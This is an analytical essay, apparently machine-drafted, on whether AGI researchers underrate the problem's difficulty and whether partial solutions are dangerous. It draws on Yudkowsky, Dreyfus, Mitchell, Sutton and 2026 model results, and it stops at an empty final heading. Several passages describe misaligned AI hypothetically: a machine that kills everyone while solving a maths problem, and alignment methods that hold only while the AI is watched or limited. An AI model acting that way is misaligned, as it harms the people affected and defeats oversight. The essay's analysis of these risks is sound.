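# Whether AGI researchers understand how hard the problem is, and whether partial solutions are dangerous

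## The two claims and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do. In the 2000s no one was close to building one, and only a small group of researchers said openly that they meant to. In *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the risks of such machines, made two claims about this group. The first is that most people who try to build AGI do not understand how hard it is. The second is that these people are harmless as individuals but dangerous as a community, because by sharing partial successes they could build a powerful machine with little precise control over it. Two days later, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he wrote that his own earlier plans had also misjudged the problem.

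People now make the same claims about the staff of the largest AI companies, who have little in common with the 2008 group. Whether the claims are true of either group depends a lot on what "AGI", "how hard" and "partial success" mean.

### How AGI split off from AI

The founders of AI wanted to build thinking machines. According to the online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007, still updated), the ambitious early projects all failed, and most of the field turned to special-purpose programs in the 1970s and 1980s. Some researchers saw these programs as steps towards the original goal. Others thought the field had abandoned that goal, and by 2000 they needed a new word for it because "AI" now mostly meant special-purpose work.

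The term "AGI" came from a search for a book title. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel, who ran small AI companies, was editing a collection with Cassio Pennachin under the working title "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, a former employee, proposed "artificial general intelligence". (Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase in a 1997 paper, but Goertzel learned of it only later.) Many AI researchers believed that machines would think one day, but *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) set its subject apart from ordinary AI by its explicit focus on engineering general intelligence "in the short term".

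The AGI research community was small. In 2004 Goertzel started an email list for AGI discussion, and in 2006 about 40 researchers came to a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland. The first full conference, AGI-08, met in Memphis in March 2008 and drew a little over 130 people; the organisers accepted 49 of the 66 papers they received. Goertzel (2007) estimated that at least 50 of the 2,000 people at a mainstream AI conference would want to talk about human-level general intelligence, and he counted that as progress. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), Goertzel said he learned at the 2006 workshop that many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, and even projects, which they hid for fear of their reputations. So the visible AGI researchers of 2008 were those willing to discuss their ambitions openly, and nobody knows how well they represented the rest.

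They also disagreed about method. Wang listed thirteen active projects in June 2007. The team behind Cyc was writing out common sense as formal statements and expected to need at least a million of them. CAM-Brain's designers wanted to evolve tens of thousands of small neural networks and wire them together. Wang's own project, NARS, was a reasoning system meant to learn from experience despite having too little knowledge and computing power. AIXI was a mathematical description of an ideal agent (a system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal), and no computer can run it. None of the thirteen was a large language model (a neural network that learns by predicting text), the kind of system most people now have in mind when they talk about AGI.

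Researchers did not agree on what "general" meant either, and they still don't. Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that an AGI need not solve every problem, only have "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". Their definition is based on the ability to learn, while most later ones are based on what a system can already do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match a well-educated adult in versatility and proficiency. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, a Chinese article on what would count as AGI's arrival, contrasts OpenAI's definition with the approaches of Google DeepMind, whose researchers grade AGI in five levels by performance and breadth, and Anthropic, which prefers to speak of "powerful AI"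 and ties the idea to risk.

One objection to the word "general" is that people are not general either. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most current definitions of AGI partly for this reason, and proposes judging a system by how fast it adapts to new tasks. Goertzel had already conceded much of this when he wrote that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general. The objection to the word is fair, but it weakens the two claims less, because they concern a machine that can do people's work, however general people are.

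The vagueness does cause a practical problem, because the same machine can count as AGI for one speaker and not for another. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). A week later the AGI Society, which grew out of the Memphis conference, compared Astra with some of the many tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that no test is generally accepted.

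### Three ways for AGI to be hard

Someone who calls AGI hard may mean the capability problem, which is making a system that can do the work, or the explanation problem, which is explaining how and why a working system does what it does. The alignment problem is making a system pursue what its makers or users intend.

Someone can solve one of these problems without solving the others, as a sheepdog illustrates. A farmer can breed a dog that herds very well without knowing what goes on in its brain. The same dog may chase the neighbour's flock whenever someone leaves the gate open, so the farmer has solved only the capability problem. A neurologist could explain a good deal about the dog's brain, but could not produce a herding dog and might be bad at calling one to heel. A good trainer can bring to heel a dog that somebody else bred, and may know no neurology.

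It follows that "they don't understand how hard it is" could be true of one problem and false of another. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay moves between them: its remark that the pioneer John McCarthy tried to build AGI and found he could not is about capability, while its complaint that project leaders wrote code without a theory precise enough for "stable self-improvement" is about explanation and alignment. (Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves the AI that will make the next improvement. The worry is that any fault in its goals would be carried along.)

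Researchers at Google DeepMind now make much the same distinctions. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose to compare AI systems with a sample of adults on each. They chose to score what a system accomplishes, regardless of how it does so. They also leave what they call propensities to other work, though they regard them as critical. Propensities are what a system tends to do rather than what it can do, such as how willing it is to take risks or how well it fits human values. A system could therefore reach the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, which would be strong evidence of capability, and its makers might still be unable to explain it or rely on it.

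Texts from the 2000s usually call the alignment problem "Friendly AI". Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used the term for AI systems that make real-world plans in pursuit of goals and whose actions benefit people without harming them. "Friendly" there describes outward behaviour and does not mean that engineers should copy human feelings of friendship into a machine. Yudkowsky mentions a case a sceptic might raise, in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and it turns the whole solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. The system does the mathematics correctly but ignores everything else that the person asking cared about.

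The older term, "Friendly AI", sets a stricter standard than "alignment", so solving alignment would not automatically solve Friendly AI. An aligned system, in the sense above, does what its makers or users intend, and they may intend something terrible or be mistaken about what is good. Yudkowsky's ideal Friendly AI would act well even if all its programmers were wrong about what "the Friendly action" was. For most of the argument about difficulty, the two can be treated as the same problem, because a developer who cannot get a system to follow any intention reliably cannot get it to follow a good one.

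Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that published *Creating Friendly AI* and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In an interview published by the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2011, Jaan Tallinn said the institute's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem in the first place.

### What a partial solution is

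A partial solution is a result, method or system that solves some but not all of the problems AGI involves. The phrase covers at least four different things, and an argument about one often does not hold for another.

A partial solution can be a finding that other people can build on, such as an algorithm, a piece of code, or just the news that some approach works. One example is the discovery that developers can improve a system mainly by scaling it, which means giving it more computation, data and parameters. A finding has an effect only when someone uses it, and the effect depends on who uses it and what they already have.

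It can also be a system that is strong in some abilities and weak in others. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models on ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth ten points. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Weighting the abilities differently would change the totals but not the zero. Newer models are far stronger but still uneven. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which 吴 describes as closer to real office work.

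It is uncertain how much we can learn from such a gap, because it can close quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the organisers' standard set-up. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools, though they admit that the intelligence credited to a model would then depend on the software around it. This seems the right choice for assessing danger, since people deploy whole systems. It also means that a weakness found in one set-up is poor evidence of a lasting limit.

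A third sort of partial solution solves the capability problem, at least for some range of tasks, but not the alignment problem. The result is a capable system without reliable goals, such as the sheepdog in the neighbour's field or the imaginary machine set to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Making such a system more capable does not make its goals reliable, and may well make the fault more harmful.

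Lastly, some alignment methods work only in part, for example until the AI reaches some level of ability or only while someone is watching. In 2001 Yudkowsky ruled out methods that rely on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. He argued that these might do very well in the short term but would fail utterly in the long term. Whether such a method is useful depends on what its users do with the time it gives them, and on whether they know where it stops working.

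In 2008, Yudkowsky described the danger that researchers would share findings that add up to a capable system whose goals nobody has secured. He compared this process to natural selection, which produced human intelligence by keeping and compounding lucky successes. He thought a community working the same way would have about as little precise control over the result.

### Who works on AGI

In 2008, "people working on AGI" meant a few academic groups and small companies, some staff of large firms, and the amateurs on the mailing list. Goertzel told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that in the years before then "people thought you were a nutcase" for talking about real thinking machines. The mood changed slowly. More than 200 people came to the fourth conference, in 2011, and the Foresight Institute's *Report on Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence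 published* quotes Goertzel as saying that it felt less like a meeting of mavericks and more like "normal science".

In 2026 the phrase mainly means the staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few rivals. A few people belong to both periods. Legg, who suggested the name to Goertzel, co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote its 2026 framework. Most of the old community is elsewhere and still holds its yearly conference. Wang complains that many people now think AGI and large language models are the same thing and have never heard of the alternatives. In 2008 Yudkowsky named Peter Norvig, then research director at Google, as the sort of first-rate mind who knew better than to attempt AGI. But in 2023 Norvig and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google published an essay arguing that AGI had already arrived.

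In the same essay, Yudkowsky warned that if a breakthrough changed the field in this way by bringing in people of Norvig's calibre, one could not infer their grasp of Friendly AI from that of the researchers then at work. Anyone who applies the first claim to the companies of 2026 therefore needs evidence about those companies. Some of it is easy to find and suggests that developers now know the problem exists, though not that they understand how hard it is. In 2011 Tallinn told GiveWell that the AI developers he had talked to were not necessarily aware of the Friendly AI problem. That would be hard to say of developers now, when DeepMind's own researchers list alignment among the things to test before a system goes into use.

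Circumstances have changed more for the second claim than for the first. Yudkowsky worried about the community because he did not find the individual researchers formidable, and no single AGI project in 2008 had many resources. Each of the leading companies now employs far more people than attended the Memphis conference, and has computing power that the whole field could not have bought in 2008. A single company can now accumulate partial successes internally, without a mailing list or a conference.

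## The case that most AGI researchers misjudge how hard the problem is

Yudkowsky made his first claim across the two essays of September 2008, mostly through stories about himself and people he had met rather than as a formal argument. It can be reconstructed as three premises: nothing tests people before they start an AGI project, people who have no good account of how minds work don't notice that they lack one, and researchers who admit they aren't ready lose status. If all three are true, a field could misjudge its problem for a long time, because its members would have little reason to find out.

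### Why the mistake would last

The first premise comes from a lunch conversation at an early AGI conference, which Yudkowsky recounts in *Above-Average AI Scientists*. He sat at the same table as the head of a funded AGI project at a major corporation, who had better credentials and more experience than he did, and plenty of computing power. When Yudkowsky made a remark about evolutionary psychology, the man turned out to be a creationist who rejected evolution because it contradicted the Bible. Until then, Yudkowsky had half assumed that a project with such enormous consequences would attract people equal to it, but he now saw that "there was no test you needed to pass".

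Yudkowsky illustrates the second premise with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who at 12 set out to write a program that would pass the Turing test and obey Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Aaronson wrote a good user interface and a routine for splitting up the input, but got stuck on the part that had to understand the question and answer it. That part is the whole problem, which a 12-year-old can't see. Yudkowsky thought many adult AGI researchers were in the same position. They liked the idea of building a mind and had a design, but did not see the missing theory as a gap. He also noticed that many of them spoke reverently of the "spiritual", which he took as a sign that they had never worked out how mental events could consist of non-mental parts.

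The third premise is in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Audiences and fellow researchers wanted to see code, or at least to hear that coding would start as soon as the money arrived. Yudkowsky challenged doubters to name anyone else who said that they intended to build an AGI, that they could not do it yet because they did not know some X, and that they were now trying to work out X. The field had a place for people who knew how to build AGI and for people who worked on narrower things because they didn't, but not for people still trying to work out how to build it. A researcher with doubts therefore had a reason to keep quiet about them, and Yudkowsky says he had absorbed the field's attitude himself.

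He also guesses at their motives, though he admits that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking. He thinks AGI researchers are frightened of being beaten by a rival or of their start-up running out of money because they know these things can happen, but a mistake of their own that kills everyone is not real to them in the same way.

This evidence does not show that most AGI researchers misjudge the problem. The creationist is one man, and the lack of an entrance test shows only that people who misjudge the problem can get in. Yudkowsky argues separately that most do misjudge it, because the field attracts people who underrate the difficulty. Many other fields have no entrance test either, but novelists and people who open restaurants usually find out before long if they have misjudged how hard the work is. AGI was unusual in 2008 because no project came close enough to the goal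 to fail in an informative way.

AI companies now get feedback on the capability problem, because customers soon tell them what a released model can't do. A company would get no comparable feedback if it misjudged how to align a system more capable than any it had built. So Yudkowsky's premises have lost much of their force for capability, but they keep most of it for alignment.

### Early success as a bad guide

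This accusation long predates Yudkowsky. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) reported that every branch of AI he looked at had an early, dramatic success and then ran into sudden, unexpected difficulty. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960, a chess program he had helped write lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

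Machine translation went the same way. Researchers quickly built mechanical dictionaries, and many of them thought they were close to a working translator. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quotes, explained that they had solved many problems, but these were the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard. Five government agencies spent about $16 million on the research in ten years.

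Dreyfus thought the underlying mistake was to picture intelligence as a continuum, on which any improvement moves towards the human end. That is like trying to reach the moon by climbing a tree, which gets you closer but won't get you there. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Bar-Hillel called this mistake the "first-step fallacy".

Dreyfus also named three human abilities that he thought computers lacked: staying vaguely aware of things at the edge of attention, telling what is essential in a situation from what is not, and tolerating ambiguity without listing every possible meaning. He did not believe anyone could break these abilities down into the separate, definite steps that a digital computer needs. He expected computers to do well at rote tasks and simple formal systems, but he thought chess and everyday activities such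 as using language would require an entirely different kind of machine.

A decade later the complaint came from inside the field, when Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, accused his fellow AI researchers of fooling themselves with names. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, he says that a programmer who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to show, and will probably mislead himself most of all. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and then seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something. Simon and his colleagues had named one of their programs the General Problem Solver. McDermott suggested that "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been a better name, according to C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*.

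He also criticized researchers who find the faults in version I of a program and then behave as if version II already existed. Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, who blogged about the paper 33 years later, liked this part best and believed that researchers still did this. Their error is less obvious than Aaronson's at 12, because they know that something is missing. But they misjudge how much work it takes to fill a gap they have identified, and their confidence discourages others from trying.

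McDermott admitted making all these mistakes himself, and he expected that people in other fields had "equally bad faults". If sloppy thinking is as common in other fields that still make progress, then his examples of it in AI are weak evidence about whether AI will succeed.

Mitchell included both complaints in a list of four fallacies. The first is to assume that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. Another is wishful naming, which she also found in the names of tests. When a program beat people on a test with "reading comprehension" in its name, journalists reported that computers read better than humans, though many such programs had learned statistical shortcuts to the right answers without learning to comprehend text. A third fallacy is to think that what is easy for people must be easy for machines. The opposite is more often true. People don't notice how much work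 their own perception and movement involve, so they leave it out when they estimate the difficulty. The last is to think that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell cites research suggesting that human thought depends on the body, and argues that it also depends on emotion and culture.

Mitchell and Yudkowsky agree that researchers underrate the problem, but they draw opposite conclusions about danger. Yudkowsky fears a superintelligent machine with a foolish goal, while Mitchell thinks the idea of such a machine comes from bad intuitions about intelligence. She argues that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests that pure rationality can exist without the emotions and common sense that accompany it in people. When Dreyfus and Mitchell call AI hard, they mainly mean that capable machines are hard to build, which suggests that thinking machines are a long way off. Yudkowsky worries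 that such machines will arrive before the alignment problem is solved. Fast progress in AI is therefore evidence against the argument about capability, but it makes Yudkowsky's argument more urgent.

### Three kinds of alchemist

Nearly everyone in this tradition uses the comparison with alchemy, and it has changed in the same way. In Dreyfus's version, alchemists distil quicksilver from what looks like dirt, which encourages them to spend several hundred years trying to turn lead into gold. They fail because they are working at the wrong level. He notes that people did eventually make gold from lead, but only once they worked at the level of the nucleus.

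In 1977 the AI researcher Terry Winograd agreed that the field was like alchemy, with people pouring substances together to see what happened and no satisfactory theory, but he pointed out that the alchemists' practical experience gave chemistry its first data. Forty years later Eric Horvitz, the director of Microsoft Research, still called the work a kind of alchemy. Mitchell, who reports both remarks, wanted AI to move to a scientific understanding of intelligence.

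Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the comparison with alchemy to today's AI companies in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Dreyfus expected researchers to fail because they lacked a theory, but Yudkowsky and Soares fear that the companies will make something very powerful by following recipes and will have only more recipes for controlling it.

### "We just need X"

Some people who think the field lacks a theory don't expect it to succeed soon without one. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with the researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the leading companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030 at under 4%. He still thought this an atrocious risk and wanted a ban. Demski put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 60%.

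Benson-Tilsen distrusts a habit of thought he calls the "we just need X" intuition. Someone sees one thing missing from present systems and concludes that AGI will follow when researchers supply it. X may be memory, continual learning, AI that does AI research, or self-play, in which a system learns by playing against itself. The mathematician Jeremy Avigad described a recent case in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). He said that companies are so interested in mathematics partly because people there see combining the insights of machine learning with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence.

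One answer to all this is that seeing no obstacles to building a mind is not the same as having a design for one, just as a bridge needs something to hold it up even if engineers can't see anything that would make it fall. Another answer is that researchers usually have only a weak form of X. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by self-play, but a child at play is doing something much richer than playing one game repeatedly against a copy of itself. It would be a mistake to assume that a system has the rest because what it does is called self-play. This is close to McDermott's point about version II.

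In the debate, Benson-Tilsen argues that general intelligence probably requires several ideas about algorithms, which a computer does not contain by default, any more than a pile of steel is a bridge. He says there is no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of these ideas. He concludes that we should be fairly uncertain about when AGI will arrive and spread our expectations over a long period. He also thinks companies cannot get such ideas faster by hiring, because most researchers never have one and a lucky researcher has one in a lifetime.

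The step about evidence matters most because the obvious reply is to point to the many new things AI can do. Benson-Tilsen responds that when a machine does something impressive, people should conclude partly that the machine is more intelligent than they expected and partly that the task needed less general intelligence than they supposed. In his view, language models get most of their concepts ready-made from people. A child, by contrast, works out what a chair is largely alone and learns the word afterwards, and he thinks AGI requires this ability to originate ideas.

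Demski agreed that the models of the time did badly on novel tasks and needed far more data than a person to learn the same thing, but he did not think fixing this required a theory of intelligence. Developers had already changed their training methods twice in ways that made models more capable, first by using human feedback for chat in 2022 and then by training models to reason through problems with checkable answers in 2024. He thought developers could deal with any further gaps one after another, because "when you fail, you can try again". Models that are good enough at programming could also help close some of those gaps by speeding up the research.

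This seems to me the best answer to the line of criticism that began with Dreyfus, because it accepts most of what the critics say. People can badly misjudge how hard a problem is and still solve it, as long as their failures do little harm. But the answer does not carry over to alignment, as Demski says, because once AI systems are superintelligent, the first problem that safety researchers miss may kill them.

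### Which gaps have closed

Many of the critics' examples of what computers lacked are now out of date. IBM's Deep Blue, a digital computer, beat the world chess champion in 1997, though thirty years after Simon's deadline. DeepMind's AlphaGo later beat top human players at Go, which Dreyfus had classed with chess. Machine translation was so ordinary by 2021 that Mitchell listed it among the things that had turned out relatively easy for machines. Digital computers are now best known for their use of natural language, which was Dreyfus's most striking example of what they could not handle.

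Dreyfus was right in a narrower sense, in that programmers never managed to write down the rules for everyday behaviour. Mitchell describes how the expert systems of the 1980s failed because human experts rely on knowledge they can't state. Dreyfus had remarked that people usually teach such skills by example and practise them without consulting rules. That roughly describes how developers train a neural network, though he did not expect this approach to work on the computers he knew.

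Nobody tests people before they become critics of AI either, and Hubert Dreyfus could also be too sure of what computers couldn't do. He argued that a mechanical arm controlled by a digital computer could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong, and the mathematician Seymour Papert (1968) made fun of him for it in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*.

Mitchell's examples are more recent, but several already look out of date. In 2021 she wrote that no one knew how to give machines common sense. By the time of the 2025 debate, Demski could say that models "basically ace" HellaSwag, a test of everyday physical intuition. Mitchell could fairly answer that a high score may again come from shortcuts, so results outside tests are better evidence. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports a sharp rise in 2026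 in the number of security flaws that people and machines are finding in software. For cURL and OpenSSL, two programs on which much of the internet relies, most of the extra reports credit AI, and it is hard to explain the discovery of real flaws as a shortcut for passing a test. In the large general databases of security flaws, however, AI credits make up only a small share of the rise.

These systems also work without a body, which suggests that a machine can do a great deal of intellectual work without thinking as people do. This does not refute the research Mitchell cites about human thought, and her point may still hold for cooking and cleaning.

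The examples from the 2025 debate have held up least well. Demski said then that a model asked to prove a new theorem would typically produce a plausible argument that assumed what it was supposed to prove. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their AI models solve ten research-level questions. Quanta Magazine describes the mood by then as closer to wonder than to shock. METR judges that mathematical discovery has likely accelerated.

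Two of the supposed gaps are harder to assess. One is the amount of data that models need. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether a neural network trained on 1,000 labelled photos of bananas could recognise a cartoon banana. A modern model would easily recognise the cartoon, but it was trained on far more than 1,000 pictures, so its success doesn't show whether 1,000 would be enough.

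The other is the ability to originate ideas. Benson-Tilsen could say that proving theorems, like earlier successes, turned out to need less general intelligence than people thought. This was a fair thing to say about chess, but it becomes less convincing with each new task. If machines end up doing all the intellectual work that people do without the missing ingredient, then AGI didn't need it. Intellectual work includes inventing concepts that other researchers want to use, however, and proving a theorem that someone else has stated doesn't show whether a machine can do that.

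### Whether Yudkowsky could judge the others

Besides the premises about tests, theory and status, Yudkowsky relied on a ranking of researchers. He wrote in *Above-Average AI Scientists* that the typical researcher at an AGI conference was better than the average scientist in mainstream AI but well below mainstream AI's best minds, and that anyone at a high enough level could see this by talking to these researchers or reading their websites.

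Goertzel objected in the comments under the essay. He doubted that Yudkowsky could assess people who thought very differently from him. In Goertzel's view, human intelligence has many sides and can't be ranked on a single scale. One can rank people at proving theorems or designing software, but nobody knew which abilities would matter most for building AGI, so a researcher who looked mediocre to Yudkowsky might be strong in the ones that mattered. Legg, who belonged to the same small community, later co-founded one of the companies that now lead the field, which supports Goertzel's objection. But Yudkowsky had said there were exceptions, and one success can't overturn a claim about the typical case.

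Yudkowsky had noticed that people with top reputations struck him as visibly more intelligent than others. He took this as a sign that he judged intelligence well and that the reputations were deserved. The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection, which Yudkowsky restated and called forceful. If Yudkowsky was picking up the same cues as everyone else, such as confidence or quickness in conversation, his impressions would match the reputations even if both were wrong.

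Yudkowsky replied that some of his evidence was hard to fake. When he talked mathematics with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, for example, the mathematics was either right or wrong. He had also rated some people he met highly for their mathematics, even though they were socially awkward and had no great reputation. Finally, he asked what he was supposed to use instead of his own impressions. If he assumed that AGI researchers were average scientists, he would have to rate them lower than he did.

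He asked those who said such judgements were too subtle to make whether someone could know enough to build a mind from scratch, reliably and alone, and still be a creationist. Goertzel strongly agreed that someone could, because he saw understanding minds as separate from beliefs about the origin of the world. Another commenter thought this missed the point, because a creationist is wrong about how the only known examples of intelligence came to exist. I find the commenter more persuasive about someone who hopes to build a mind from a theory. The objection matters much less for someone who trains a large network and looks at what comes out, which is how the most capable systems were made.

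The ranking may matter less than either side supposed, because Yudkowsky's best example of someone who misjudged the problem is himself, and he did not consider himself mediocre. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he says that in 1997 he proposed AI designs that would have been disastrous if they had worked, and that he did not see this until late 2002. In between, he noticed the problem of Friendly AI but carried on. He had careful arguments for going ahead at full speed, and had told himself that they allowed for the risk of a fundamental error. If his account is right, high intelligence does not protect people from misjudging the problem, and a field full of first-rate scientists could misjudge it too.

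A reader commenting on the essay asked Yudkowsky how much these failures had lowered his confidence in what he now believed. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, addressed the issue at length in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which reviews Yudkowsky's early misjudgements and argues that people should be wary of deferring to him about the risks of AI.

Yudkowsky had already answered the general charge in the 2008 essay. He did not play down the errors, and he drew from them the rule that one should not proceed until one knows positively that the ground is safe. He complained that people still ignorant of the dangers treated their ignorance as an argument, asking how he could be so sure that they wouldn't win the lottery. One can see the sense in the rule without trusting Yudkowsky's forecasts. But the rule is only as sound as the assumption that a wrong step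 would be fatal, and his record is a fair reason to want evidence for that assumption from someone else.

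## The case that AGI can be built without understanding intelligence

Under Yudkowsky's rule, builders must know that it is safe to continue before they do. However, natural selection produced human intelligence without a plan or a theory of how minds work. It favored animals that left more offspring, and human intelligence emerged after several hundred million years of nervous system evolution. So producing intelligence can't require a theory of intelligence, and a builder who lacks one may still succeed.

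Yudkowsky accepts this much, since he used evolution as a model of what the AGI community might do. A company doesn't have a whole planet or an enormous amount of time, as evolution did, but its engineers can look at a failed design, guess what went wrong and borrow a part from another design. In the comments under his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky guessed that one engineer does about as much design work in a year as evolution does in a million. At that rate, a few thousand engineers would match a few billion years of evolution in one year. The figure is only a guess, and people's efforts don't add up so neatly, but it makes the time evolution took look like a weaker reason to doubt that a company could build AGI this way.

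Another reader of that essay, who admitted to understanding little about AI, suspected that AGI would come from small, continuous improvements to services such as Google search. This reader thought that most of the benefit of innovation comes from gradually improving existing products, and that many ordinary workers therefore matter more than one genius. Someone replied that gradual improvements depend on earlier breakthroughs.

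Both were partly right. In 2017 researchers at Google designed the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to improve machine translation, an ordinary commercial service. They did not need a theory of how the mind works to do it. But the transformer was a new idea, and the large gains came later, when companies trained much bigger networks from scratch instead of gradually updating an existing product such as Google search.

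### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for building AGI without a theory of intelligence comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a cycle in the history of AI. Researchers build their knowledge of a subject into their programs, which always helps at first and which they find satisfying. Eventually it stops helping and can even get in the way, and then someone overtakes them with a more general method that uses far more computation.

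Sutton attributes the cycle to the falling price of computation. The price has dropped exponentially for decades, but a research project lasts only a few years, so researchers plan as if the amount of computation available to them were fixed. If it were, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve performance.

In chess, Deep Blue won in 1997 by searching through huge numbers of moves. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use the special structure of the game, and they complained that people didn't play by searching this way. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, combined with learning by self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that used knowledge about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes, and later dropped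 them for networks that learn from examples what to look for.

Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop trying to write them down. He argues that they should build only methods that can discover those contents, and that search and learning are the two that seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

In all four of his examples, a program can find out whether it has succeeded, which helps general methods. A game ends in a win or a loss, and a transcript either matches what the speaker said or does not. More computation helps much less when the program has no way to determine which results to keep.

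Even if the argument is right, builders may still need ideas. Self-play is one, and convolution is another, which builds into a vision network the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. These ideas are about how a machine can find things out, whereas the losing programs contained knowledge people already had. Benson-Tilsen could accept all of Sutton's examples and still say that a few ideas about how machines can find things out are missing.

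Recent evidence suggests that human insight still helps when computation is scarce. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to a contest that limits hardware and running time and bars internet access. The entry scored 87.22 and 75.56 on the public leaderboards for two reasoning tests. Much of the work went into fitting a model with 176 billion parameters onto small machines. But the system also instructs its AI agents to work somewhat as scientists do, testing guesses about a game's rules with a few moves at a time and recording which rules they have confirmed and which they have ruled out. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single component. Sutton's argument allows for this, because he accepts that human knowledge helps in the short term. It is less clear whether the next generation of models will need such instructions.

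GPT-6 Astra suggests that it may not. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and developed its own shorthand for planning moves. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of this kind, calls the result "extraordinarily" vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He was right that symbols would be useful, but if the ability came from training, Sutton was also right, because nobody had to write the symbols in. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because OpenAI has published little about how it made the model.

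### How developers train a large model

A language model calculates a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. It does this by converting the text to numbers and combining them with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Before training, the parameters are random, so the output is nonsense.

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The farmer whistled and the dog came back." The training program feeds the model the words up to "dog", and the model gives the next word, "came", a probability of 1%. The program then calculates a penalty called the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is 4.6 for a probability of 1%, 0.7 for 50% and zero for certainty. The program uses calculus to work out, for each parameter, whether raising or lowering it slightly would have reduced the loss. It moves every parameter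 a tiny step in the better direction and goes on to more text.

The program repeats this until it has gone through trillions of words. Grammar helps a model predict them, and so does almost any other knowledge or skill. A model that can multiply, for instance, can better predict what follows "17 times 3 is". No programmer has to write a multiplication routine, because the training program keeps any parameter change that improves the prediction.

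At this point the model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers. They also give it problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model tries each problem many times, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely.

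People choose the training text and problems, the general form of the calculation, and what counts as success. Training sets the value of every parameter, and people can complete every stage without knowing what any parameter does.

### What scaling laws predict

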